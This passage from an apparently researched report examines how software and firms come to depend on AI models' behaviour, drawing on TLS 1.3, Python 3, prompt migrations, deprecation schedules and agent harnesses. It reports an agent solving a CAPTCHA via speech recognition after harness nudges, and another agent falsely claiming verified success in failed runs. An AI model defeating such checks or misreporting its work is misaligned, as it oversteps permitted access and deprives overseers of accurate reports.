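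Hyrum's law, a rule of thumb from engineering practice, predicts that somebody will depend on any given behaviour. It doesn't predict how many people will or how much a change would disrupt them, and the only user affected may be one firm that can fix its program in an afternoon. But the law applies more widely to AI models than to most software, because developers promise so little about how a model will behave. A behaviour specification describes what the developer is aiming for, and hardly any of it is a promise to customers that the next version will behave the same way.

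### A new protocol disguised as the old one

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. When a browser connects, it sends the number of the newest version it supports, and the server should reply with the newest version they both support. If a browser offers 3.4 to a server that supports only TLS 1.2, which is numbered 3.3 in the protocol, the server should choose 3.3. For years no browser sent a number higher than 3.3, so servers that mishandled higher numbers appeared to work correctly.

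When engineers tried using the version number 3.4 for TLS 1.3, more than 3 per cent of servers disconnected in many measurements (Sullivan, *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, Cloudflare, December 2017). Browser makers would not release an update that broke so many websites, because people expect websites to keep working when they update a browser.

Browser makers had met the same problem with TLS 1.2, and had worked around it by making the browser retry with older and older versions whenever a connection failed. An attacker could fake those failures and push the browser back to SSL 3.0, a predecessor of TLS from the 1990s. In October 2014 a researcher published a serious attack on SSL 3.0, known as POODLE, and the workaround had exposed most of the web to it. Browsers dropped SSL 3.0 immediately, because very few sites still needed it. Firefox dropped the retries in 2015 and Chrome in 2016,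 after most of the faulty sites had repaired their servers.

The designers of TLS 1.3 had browsers keep sending the version number 3.3, which stands for TLS 1.2, and put the real version number in an extra field that older servers ignored. This worked with the servers, but many of the "middleboxes" that companies and mobile networks use to inspect or block traffic also rejected anything unfamiliar. In February 2017, Firefox's connections to Cloudflare succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time with TLS 1.2 and 96.1 per cent with TLS 1.3. For Chrome's connections to Gmail, the figures were 98.3 and 92.3 per cent.

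In October 2017, Eric Rescorla wrote to the protocol designers' mailing list, putting the additional failure rate at about 3.4 per cent for Chrome, about 1.5 per cent for Firefox and almost zero for Facebook. The companies had tested different populations by different methods, so the figures reliably show only that a small minority of connections failed, which was enough to delay the release.

The designers then disguised TLS 1.3 further by putting back several obsolete fields they had removed, which made a new connection look like a resumed TLS 1.2 connection. With these changes, TLS 1.3 connections succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time in Chrome, against 98.6 per cent for TLS 1.2, and 98.37 per cent of the time in Firefox, against 98.42 per cent. Both browsers turned TLS 1.3 on by default in 2018, and its share of connections to Cloudflare rose from 0.06 per cent in December 2017 to between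 5 and 6 per cent in May 2018.

The improvement arrived more than a year late, and the engineers and the public bore the consequences of mistakes made mostly by the equipment makers. The disguise remains in the 2026 edition of the TLS 1.3 standard from the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, as "Middlebox Compatibility Mode". Engineers working on QUIC, a newer protocol, had less compatibility to preserve. *Prohibit TLS 1.3 middlebox compatibility mode*, a proposal from April 2020, would forbid the disguise in QUIC and points out that the fields involved carry no meaning.

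The engineers also tried to stop this from happening again. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) reserves sets of meaningless values, 16 in most cases, which a browser can include among the options it offers. A correctly written server ignores them, as it should ignore anything it doesn't recognise. A faulty one fails while its maker is still testing it, instead of years later when thousands of copies are in use. The browser should pick the values at random, because if it always sent the same ones, a programmer might write a server that ignores only those. But Benjamin warns against varying them on every connection, because a faulty server might then fail on one attempt and work on the retry, and nobody would notice the fault.

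GREASE covers only the parts of the protocol where browsers send the meaningless values. Sullivan notes that it does not protect against middleboxes, and that some printers rejected TLS 1.3 even with GREASE in use, because their software already used one of TLS 1.3's extension numbers for something else.

Variation in a model's answers has some of the same effect, since programs have to tolerate it from the start. But when a disposition shows up in nearly every answer, programs are rarely tested without it. If a model has always refused a certain request, a program that would malfunction on receiving an answer will pass every test until the refusals stop.

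### Eleven years from Python 2 to Python 3

In December 2008, the maintainers of the programming language Python released Python 3.0, which deliberately broke compatibility with Python 2. Python 2 let programs mix ordinary text with raw bytes. Programs that did this worked in tests with plain English, then crashed when a customer's name had an accent. The maintainers could not fix this without breaking existing programs, so they put the fix in a new version along with other corrections.

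Some of the changes in Python 3 were obvious. For example, a program that used the old form of the print command would not run. Others were easier to miss, such as the change to division. Dividing 5 by 2 gave 2 in Python 2 and gives 2.5 in Python 3, so a program could keep running but produce different results. Anthropic's migration guide separates "breaking changes" from "behavior changes" for much the same reason.

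The maintainers of existing programs had to do the work of moving them to Python 3, and most gained little from it at first. A program could move only when every library it used had moved, and library maintainers had little reason to hurry while their users were still on Python 2. In 2012 Python's developers restored the old `u` prefix for text strings, mainly so that people could write code that ran on both versions.

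In 2014, Python's developers postponed the end of support for Python 2 from 2015 to 2020. In the annual survey run by the Python Software Foundation and the software company JetBrains, 75 per cent of respondents mainly used Python 3 in 2017, nine years after its release, rising to 84 per cent in 2018, 90 per cent in 2019 and 94 per cent in 2020. Programmers who answer such surveys are probably more up to date than most, and the survey did not count old programs that nobody was working on.

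This time the deadline held, and support ended on 1 January 2020, with one last release that April. By then the maintainers of many major libraries had pledged to drop Python 2, and Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, had already dropped it in December 2017. Users who stayed on Python 2 therefore went without new features and, increasingly, without security fixes. Old programs could still run, though, and companies such as Red Hat kept patching Python 2 for their customers.

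### Keeping an insurance plan

People also stick with an old choice when no technical barrier stops them from switching and they don't have to wait for others to switch. Ben Handel measured this in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets* (2013), using records from a large American employer. One year the employer changed its health plans and required every employee to choose again, with no default. In later years, employees who did nothing kept their existing plan, even though prices changed considerably.

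The compulsory choice let Handel compare what employees picked when they had to decide with what the same people did once they could keep their plan by doing nothing. He could also look at new recruits, who chose at the new prices and had no old plan to keep. For some existing employees, the price changes made their plan worse than another one on offer whatever their medical bills turned out to be, and most of them still kept it. Handel's statistical model implied that the average employee behaved as if switching plans cost $2,032.

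That figure includes the bother of filling in forms, failure to notice the new prices, and anything else that kept people where they were. It comes from one employer and an expensive product, so it would be a mistake to apply the amount to AI subscriptions. But it shows that inertia can be large even when switching takes little work, and that an organisation can interrupt it by making everybody choose. A developer does something similar when it retires a model and lets customers pick the replacement.

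Handel also found that reducing inertia could make employees worse off overall. Healthier people would leave the most generous plan, its price would rise for those who remained, and the welfare loss from this sorting would roughly double.

### Why some of these changes went through

The old design lasted longest where nobody could withdraw it. Nobody can replace all the world's keyboards and retrain its typists, and the designers of TLS could not replace the middleboxes in companies' networks. Python's maintainers could at least end their support for Python 2. Facebook, which runs both its apps and the servers behind them, reported that TLS 1.3 carried more than half of its internet traffic by August 2018. A few months earlier, the protocol had accounted for only 5 or 6 per cent of connections at Cloudflare.

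AI developers are in at least as strong a position as Facebook. They serve most of their models from their own computers or those of a few cloud hosts, so when they shut down an old version, every request to it fails. Downloaded models are more like Python 2, because people can keep running them after the developer stops supporting them.

It also mattered whether people could switch independently. The employees in Handel's study could, but Python programmers had to wait until their libraries were updated. A firm that calls a model from its own software can usually rewrite its prompts itself, but a firm that bought a finished product has to wait for the company that built it to do so.

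Whether people switch also depends on how much the person doing the work gains. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* states the condition formally: people have no reason to move on their own unless the present value of the future gain exceeds the switching cost. Dvorak's 5 per cent gain rarely met that test. For many programs, moving to Python 3 didn't meet it either until the end of support for Python 2 made staying harder. A model's retirement date changes the calculation in the same way, but more abruptly, because staying is no longer possible.

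In two respects, AI models look more like the cases that went badly. First, much of the reliance on their behaviour is hidden, as it was with TLS, so neither the developer nor the customer can easily estimate what a change will break. Second, the developer has revenue to lose. Python is free, so its maintainers lost no sales when they angered people, but browser makers, who compete for users, held back a better protocol because a few per cent of connections failed.

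A developer may be able to withdraw a model version without getting rid of its disposition. TLS 1.3 replaced most of the protocol's internals but kept the appearance of the earlier version, because too much network equipment expected it. Lock-in would most likely take this form for models served from the developer's computers. The developer would retire the old version on schedule but train its successor to keep a habit the developer would rather have dropped.

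## Prompts and application code that rely on a model's behaviour

Customers' software often works less well when the model it relies on changes, which gives the model's developer a commercial reason to keep the old behaviour in the new model.

### How a habit becomes a requirement

Suppose a shop wants to sort the emails it receives. An engineer writes a prompt asking a model to label each email as a complaint, an order or a question, and tries it on a few dozen real emails. Some labels are wrong, so the engineer rewords the prompt and tries again until the results look good. The final prompt suits that model because it corrects the model's mistakes and leaves out whatever the model already did unasked. For example, if the model already labelled angry questions as complaints and the shop liked that, the prompt has no rule about angry questions.

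The engineer then writes a *parser*, a short piece of code that reads the label from the model's answer and passes it to the rest of the software. This model always answers with a single word, so the parser handles only one-word answers. A later model that answers "This looks like a complaint" may be just as accurate, but the parser cannot extract the label from that sentence.

Finally, the engineer saves the emails and their labels as tests to run whenever the software changes. If the saved labels are the ones the model gave, the tests count all its borderline decisions as correct. A new model can then fail because it labels some emails differently, even if its labels are better. These dependencies are examples of Hyrum's law, since the model's developer never promised one-word answers or a particular way of labelling angry questions.

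### Refusals as a hidden safety layer

Software can also rely on things the model won't do. Imagine a company that builds a homework helper for teenagers. Before the launch, staff test it with alarming requests, such as asking how to make a weapon, and the model refuses them all, so they decide the app doesn't need its own filter. The model's refusals are now the app's only protection against such requests, although nothing in its code refers to them.

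The developer may later make the model less cautious, because refusing too much is also a flaw. Anthropic did this when it cut interventions on medical and biology questions. A pharmacist would welcome a straight answer about the dangerous dose of a common painkiller, but the homework company might not want its app to give that answer to a 14-year-old. Its tests would not reveal the change if they contained only homework questions. The company would notice a stricter model more easily, because pupils and teachers would complain if it refused to discuss poison gas in the First World War.

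The company could fairly easily protect its app against the looser model by adding its own instructions or filter, and by including requests in its tests that the app should decline. But the company doesn't know it needs to do this, and a cautious model developer might keep excessive refusals to protect customers it cannot identify. The developer would have much less reason to keep them if it gave customers advance notice of the change, with sample requests that the new model will answer.

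### Tursio's forced migrations

In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe what happened when their company, Tursio, had to change models. Tursio sells a search product that lets a firm's staff question the firm's databases in ordinary English. The product converts each question into database operations such as filtering and sorting, which takes 33 calls to language models on average. More than 100 installations run thousands of queries a day.

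Tursio built the product on GPT-4-32k in 2023. In June 2024 OpenAI announced that it would shut that model down a year later, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. In April 2025 OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would retire GPT-4.5-preview too, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.1.

With GPT-4-32k, Tursio's prompts had passed all of the company's tests. The same prompts passed 98 per cent of them with GPT-4.1 and 97.3 per cent with GPT-4.5-preview. Small failure rates can matter a lot in a product that makes so many calls. If each of 33 calls went wrong once in 100 times, independently, and any mistake spoiled the result, 28 per cent of queries would fail. (That is an illustration, since Tursio reports failed tests and not failed customer queries.)

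Some of the failures involved formatting. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes returned answers that Tursio's parser could not read, or added messages such as "could not find". In other cases the new models misunderstood the data, for example by taking a column called TIMES_LATE to refer to time. GPT-4.1 was also less likely to infer steps that users hadn't asked for. When a user asked for figures "over time", it tended to leave out the sorting step because the user hadn't mentioned sorting. OpenAI had warned in its prompting guide for GPT-4.1 that "implicit rules are no longer being as strongly inferred".

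GPT-4.1's tendency to guess less is a change in disposition, since it could fill in the missing steps when Tursio told it to. The old prompt for extracting filters from a question had three short instructions and some examples. The new one specified the exact output format, including what to return if there were no filters, and told the model to infer columns that the user had not named. Tursio's prompts grew from a few lines to a page, and GPT-4.1 passed every test with them.

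The first migration took a couple of months. Tursio then put together 110 test questions based on hundreds of real workloads, ranging from simple requests to ones that leave a lot unsaid. Its engineers run these questions on a new model, rewrite the prompts behind any failures using the developer's prompting guide, and repeat until everything passes. They then run the product's ordinary tests, and if any fail, they add questions to the set and start again. Tripathi and colleagues report that this procedure cuts a migration to a couple of weeks.

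This is one company's account of its own product, and the procedure may not account for the whole result. GPT-4.5-preview and GPT-4.1 shared several faults, so a fix for one would often have helped with the other. Database queries also have right answers, whereas a firm whose product depends on a reassuring tone would find it harder to write 110 questions that show whether a new model still has that tone.

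### Better on average, worse on some tasks

Firms often use average benchmark scores to decide whether to upgrade to a new model. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how much those averages can hide. They compared GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by changing only the model's name in each request, as a customer might when upgrading. The 900 test items were 500 graduate-level knowledge questions, 100 hard olympiad mathematics problems and 300 prompts with precise instructions about the answer. Each model attempted each item 50 times between 30 July and 13 August 2026, for a total of 135,000 answers.

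The repetition matters because a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Xu and Wu counted an item as reliably changed only if the number of correct answers differed by at least 10 out of 50, or 20 percentage points. The difference also had to pass Fisher's exact test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. Testing hundreds of items would normally produce many false alarms, so they applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5 per cent.

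To check the procedure, they shuffled the labels showing which model gave each answer and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. Shuffling removes any real difference between the models, so the procedure should find no reliable changes in the shuffled data, and it found practically none. In the real data, it found both improvements and regressions in every comparison.

| Upgrade | Type of item | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
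|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
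| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In the six comparisons where the average rose, between 4.4 and 8.3 per cent of items still got reliably worse. For example, GPT-5.5 followed instructions better than GPT-5.4 on average, but it did reliably worse on 25 of the 300 prompts. A firm whose product relied on tasks like those 25 would have got worse results after upgrading.

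A firm that runs each test only once will miss many of these regressions. Xu and Wu simulated a single run by picking one answer at random from each model for each item. Only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions showed up in that run as a change from a right answer to a wrong one. About half of all such changes in the run were not reliable regressions.

The fall in instruction following between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how strictly formatting was scored. Under strict scoring, the average fell from 64.6 to 60.7 per cent. The benchmark also has a looser official score, which ignores certain formatting differences, such as asterisks that make a required opening word bold. Loose scoring adds 5.1 points to GPT-5.5's result and 9.0 to Sol's. Both then score 69.7 per cent, and the fall shrinks from 3.9 points to 0.04.

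So Sol carried out about as many of the instructions, but its output was more often in slightly the wrong form. A strict parser would reject an answer with stray asterisks, even though a human reader might not mind them. In such cases a customer could avoid much of the work of upgrading by making the parser more tolerant, which might take only a few lines of code.

Sol also became more expensive to run on these prompts. Its average output rose from 982 to 1,453 tokens (the word fragments that developers charge for), but total use on the median request rose much less, from 992 to 1,118. A minority of very long outputs therefore caused most of the increase. Xu and Wu cite OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who said that before launching Sol the team had focused on average and median use and missed cases of much heavier use. Output tokens normally include a model's hidden reasoning, so these figures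 do not show whether Sol's visible answers became longer.

Xu and Wu chose benchmarks with many items that the models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Everyday workloads probably include more easy tasks, and so would show fewer reliable changes. The study also provides almost no evidence about character, because only 10 of the 135,000 answers were refusals and Xu and Wu did not score tone or flattery.

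### Models as graders

Many teams now use one model to grade another's output or to decide which search results are relevant. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama with the same grading prompts. Each model rated the relevance of passages to search queries from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared its ratings with human ones. They used the UMBRELA prompt, which asks for the rating directly, and the EXAM method, which rates how well a passage answers a list of questions about the query and then works out an overall rating.

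With UMBRELA, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with the human ratings from 55.8 to 35.6 per cent on one dataset and from 60.3 to 38.7 per cent on another. Across both datasets, 28 per cent of all ratings went from right to wrong, so GPT-5 mini got wrong about half of the ratings that GPT-4o mini had got right. (The paper describes the 28 per cent as a share of the older model's correct ratings, but its accuracy figures are consistent only with a share of all ratings.) With EXAM, the same replacement improved agreement slightly, from 39.0 to 45.1 per cent and from 50.4 to 51.4 per cent.

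Smaller updates could be much less disruptive. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced 3.7 Flash, only 2.3 per cent of UMBRELA ratings went from right to wrong.

Yu and colleagues then used Gemini 3.8 Flash to compare the reasoning of older and newer Gemini Flash models wherever the newer one did worse. With UMBRELA, it attributed 31.3 per cent of the regressions to giving too much weight to one detail and 13.9 per cent to reading the criteria too strictly. With EXAM, the largest group of regressions (33.3 per cent) was marginally relevant passages that the newer model had rated completely irrelevant.

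These results suggest that a model's reading of a vague word like "relevant" can change between versions and disrupt a process that relied on the earlier reading. They are not strong evidence, because a model from the same family made the diagnoses and the researchers checked only 50 of them by hand.

A firm that upgrades its product's model and its grading model together will have trouble interpreting the test results. If scores fall, the product may have got worse or the grader may have got stricter. The firm could keep the old grader during the change, but only until its developer retires it.

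The studies by Tripathi, Xu and Yu and their respective colleagues mainly measured whether answers were correct and in the right form. A firm that relies on a model's politeness or willingness to disagree can learn from them that averages are a poor guide, but it can't learn how much its own product would suffer.

### Training a new model to repeat old answers

Research on this problem goes back at least to 2023, when *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared dated snapshots of OpenAI's models. Xu and Wu credit the paper with early large-scale evidence that the models' behaviour shifted between snapshots.

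A year later, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, proposed a way for developers to reduce the disruption. They counted "negative flips", items the old model got right and the new one got wrong. When they fine-tuned Llama 1 and Llama 2, two generations of Meta's downloadable models, on the same language-understanding task, accuracy rose only from 72.7 to 72.9 per cent, but 10.3 per cent of the items were negative flips.

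As a remedy, the researchers trained a *compatibility adapter*, a small set of extra weights on top of the new model. The adapted model predicts the next word or word fragment of a text whose continuation is already known. Training pushes it towards the new model's predictions when it is correct and towards the old model's when it makes a mistake.

In the Llama example, the adapter cut negative flips by about 40 per cent, to 6.1 per cent of items, and raised accuracy to 79.5 per cent. It reduced flips much less when the new model was far better than the old one, and in one such case they rose slightly.

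Echterhoff and colleagues also wanted the new model to repeat some of the old one's mistakes. They argue that when both models would get an answer wrong, users are better off with the same wrong answer as before, because they may have learned how to deal with it. This makes sense for a harmless quirk that nobody knows how to fix. But the researchers warn that an adapter could also pass on the old model's biases, a risk they did not investigate. A developer that used the technique to avoid disrupting its customers might pass on the old model's habit of flattering users by agreeing with them.

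Customers who only rent access to a model cannot attach such an adapter because they don't have the weights. Echterhoff and colleagues tested the adapter only on small downloadable models, so their work shows how a developer could deliberately preserve old behaviour, but not that any large developer does.

### How long a model lasts

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a public model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but says previews may get as little as two weeks.

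Google's dates in the table below come from its release notes, its *model versions* and, for November and December 2026, Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the starting date is the snapshot date in the model's name, which may be earlier than its release.

| Model | Snapshot or release | Notice | Withdrawal | Approximate life | Notice period |
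|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (oldest listed snapshot) | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 1 Oct 2026 | 1 Apr 2027 | 17 months | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 Feb 2024 | 30 Jun 2025 | 5 Jan 2026 | 22 months | 6 months |
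| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Jun 2026 | 5 Aug 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 Nov 2025 | 23 Nov 2026 | 22 Jan 2027 | 15 months | 60 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | 2 Nov 2026 | 1 Dec 2026 | 17 months | 29 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 5 months | Same day |
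| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 weeks | Same day |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 1 Dec 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 | 9 weeks | 14 days |

OpenAI gave customers half its stated minimum notice for the retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Its policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gives no reason for either model. Anthropic's formal notice period is short, but the company also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, normally a year after release. For Claude Fable 5.2, that date is 9 November 2027.

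When OpenAI or Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail, so the customer finds out at once. Google sends the requests to a different model. The application keeps running, but its behaviour can change without the customer noticing. Google assures users of Gemini 4 Argon that their integrations will keep working after it moves them to Gemini 4 Carbon, because both models accept the same requests. It also warns that Carbon may think for longer on complex tasks and so cost more. The assurance covers only the format of requests, so a prompt that took several attempts to get right on Argon may need more work on Carbon.

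Companies between the model developer and the customer add further uncertainty. In *Why gemini 2.5 flash is removed?*, aamran, a customer of the voice-agent company Retell AI, complains that an agent stopped working properly after Retell replaced the model for which aamran had written its prompts. Retell switched models on 2 May 2026 because it expected Google to shut Gemini 2.5 Flash down on 17 June. Google did not begin rerouting requests until 1 December.

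Waiting to switch models was also risky. Customers in a Google forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, reported that their requests had begun to fail before the published shutdown date of 16 October. One wrote that an application was "completely offline".

These timetables make it hard to argue that customers' dependence keeps particular versions in service, though a disposition may outlast the versions that had it. In at least one case, customers wanted a disposition removed. Google says that Gemini 3.6 Flash, released about two months after Gemini 3.5 Flash, addressed developers' complaints about wordy output. Paying for every token gives customers a reason to object to wordiness that doesn't apply to flattery.

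### Whether migration gets cheaper

Tursio's experience supports the hope that these deadlines can reduce lock-in. A firm that expects to change models every year or so has a reason to write good tests, make its parsers tolerant and avoid relying on a model's quirks. These steps make the next change easier, so the model's developer has less reason to keep a flawed disposition.

This works only if models last long enough. If a migration takes two weeks and each model lasts a year, a team spends about 4 per cent of its time on migrations. If each model lasts nine weeks, like Gemini 4 Argon, that rises to about 22 per cent. A small firm could not keep that up, and would probably accept whatever model came next and fix only what customers complained about.

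The tests also need upkeep. OpenAI scheduled Evals, its service for running such tests, to close on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move to another tool, Promptfoo. However, it now suggests that customers ask its coding agent, Codex, to migrate their projects. That could save much of the labour of rewriting prompts and code, although somebody still has to decide what counts as a good result.

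That decision can preserve a flaw. In the earlier property valuation example, the firm might have saved the sycophantic model's valuations as the expected results in its tests. A more independent model would fail those tests. An engineer following a procedure like Tursio's would then reword the prompt until the new model also accepted the values that the firm suggested. The firm would have spent two weeks restoring a flaw that the developer had fixed.

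## Agent tools built around one model's habits

When a model changes, firms that use agents have to adjust more than their prompts. An agent may take hundreds of steps by itself, and the harness around it contains rules for what happens after each step. Some of those rules would suit any model, but others depend on what one model tends to do.

### What a harness contains

A harness runs in a loop. It sends the model the task, a list of tools and a record of the work so far. The model outputs an action, such as running a command or changing a file. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model marks the task as finished or the run reaches a limit.

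A typical coding harness surrounds this loop with tool definitions, a format for editing files, a way to shorten or store the record when it gets too long, rules about what the agent may do without permission, and checks on the finished work.

Permission rules mostly work the same way for any model. According to OpenAI, its coding agent Codex runs with network access off by default and can usually change files only in the folder it is working on. But these rules don't cover whether a permitted command is a good idea. According to an interview about Codex in Turing Post, the harness faithfully executes the model's requests, and the judgement about which are appropriate comes from the model. A programmer who connects another company's model to the open-source harness keeps the folder restrictions but gets that model's judgement instead.

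Assumptions about a model's disposition are easiest to see in the rules for when an agent stops, asks for help, gives up or claims success. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses and found cases of each. OpenHands, an open-source harness, ends a run when the model repeats a failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi K3, a Chinese model, kept sending an edit without the text to be inserted. Kimi K3 avoided the mistake in openJiuwen, a harness with separate tools for writing and editing files.

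PI, a minimal harness with four tools, puts no time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs hung on a final command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra did well in PI partly because it set its own time limit on more than half of its commands, though nobody had promised that it would. If a later GPT model dropped this habit, PI users' agents would hang more often, even though PI itself had not changed.

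In one task, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors. In three harnesses it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two of the harnesses ended the run there, and the agent scored zero. The third, openJiuwen, automatically sent the model a message to continue with the original task. After the second such message, the model installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the test and passed it. These messages are useful for a model that tends to stop too early, but here the model had stopped where a person arguably ought to decide.

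Claims of success were even less reliable. Li and colleagues read all 45 of Kimi K3's failures in openJiuwen on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. The agent finished with a report in 35 of them, and each time it claimed to have verified all the requirements. openJiuwen asks the model to check its work again before finishing, but this did not decide the outcome in any of the pairs of runs the researchers compared. On one task, building a simulated games console, the model spent seven more turns repeating its own faulty test and again reported a perfect result.

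### Context anxiety and the harness parts it left behind

In September 2025, Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Marcu (2025), in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, explains that the model approached problems and managed its own work so differently that Cognition had to rethink Devin's architecture. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, highlights two new habits from Cognition's account: the model wrote notes to itself in files, and it summarised aggressively as it neared the end of its context window. According to fischerafael, in *The model that learned to worry*, it also rushed to finish and consistently underestimated how much of that window it had left.

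Marcu mentions a few days of internal testing but doesn't say how long the rebuilding took. Planning scores rose by 18 per cent and end-to-end scores by 12 per cent. How much of this came from the new harness is unclear, because Marcu credits the 12 per cent gain to the model, while Cognition elsewhere credits a gain of the same size to the rebuilt product. Customers who preferred the old Devin could keep it.

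Anthropic's engineers had seen the same tendency to rush, which they call "context anxiety". They fixed it by having the harness clear the context window and start a fresh agent with written notes on the state of the work. When they tried the harness with Claude Opus 4.5, released later in 2025, the tendency was gone. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight". According to AI Engineer's summary of a talk, Anthropic's speaker added that the leftover resets slowed the agent and sometimes discarded stored context it could have reused.

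Opus 4.6 made more of the harness unnecessary. An engineer at Anthropic had built a system in which one agent planned an application, a second wrote it in short "sprints", and a third tested each sprint. The tester was a separate agent because agents tend to praise their own work. With Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the sprints and tested only once, at the end. The writing agent then worked coherently for over two hours. The engineer kept the planner because the writing agent built less ambitious applications without it, and the tester still found missing features. The engineer had first tried to simplify everything at once, but that failed and didn't show which parts mattered, so the engineer removed one part at a time.

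Companies that support many models do this kind of work continually. Heule and Katz describe in *Continually improving our agent harness* how Cursor, which makes a code editor, spends weeks fitting its harness to each new model before launch. That is roughly how long a prompt migration took Tursio. The talk that AI Engineer summarises gives a longer estimate of weeks or months for a rigid harness built around an older model.

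In all these cases the harness adapted to the model. Context anxiety was a known flaw, and although both Anthropic and its customers had built software around it, Anthropic's next models did not have it. A workaround usually does little harm once the flaw is gone, so customers have little reason to object to the fix. They have more to lose when a harness depends on a habit, as PI depends on the model setting its own time limits. If such a habit were also harmful, the model's developer would find it harder to remove than context anxiety.

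### The same model in several harnesses

If harnesses were closely fitted to particular models, moving a model to another harness should usually hurt its performance. Li and colleagues found very large differences on Terminal-Bench 4. The table shows how many of the 63 tasks each model completed.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | 7 |
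| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | 11 |
| PI | 19 | 38 | 7 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | 18 |
| The developer's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 31 | 35 | not tested |

Li and colleagues found that Claude beat GPT in OpenHands but lost to it by 19 tasks in PI. However, they counted only one run per task, and agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured that variation. They ran seven models in three harnesses, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 difficult programming tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks at the median. Changing the harness also changed 13 per cent, while changing the model changed 26 per cent. A model edited much the same files in each harness, which suggests that its way of working comes mostly from the model rather than the harness.

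If repeated runs varied as much on Terminal-Bench, about 8 of the 63 outcomes would change by chance. That could explain GPT's gain of seven tasks from OpenHands to PI, but not Claude's loss of 17.

Liu and Han also found a few pairings in which the harness clearly mattered. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 percentage points with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't prompt the model to continue when an answer hit the length limit. OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model on the difficult tasks. One model also cost three to four times as much in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest.

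Improvements to a harness can carry over to models that nobody designed them for. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a harness that was tuned automatically with GPT-5.4 and then, without further tuning, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 70.0 to 73.8 per cent. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, changed how a harness shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work. With a small context window, this raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. The same change also helped three other models.

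The evidence is mixed on whether better models need less fitting to a particular harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compares ten models in seven harnesses. On one measure, weaker models' scores tended to vary more between harnesses (a correlation of −0.73 between a model's average score and its variation). On a stricter measure, which counts only full marks, this correlation nearly disappeared.

So most firms could probably change the model inside a harness without losing much, and might gain if the new model is better. A few would end up with a model that works badly in their harness, and they would have to run tests to find out.

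### Training a model inside its maker's harness

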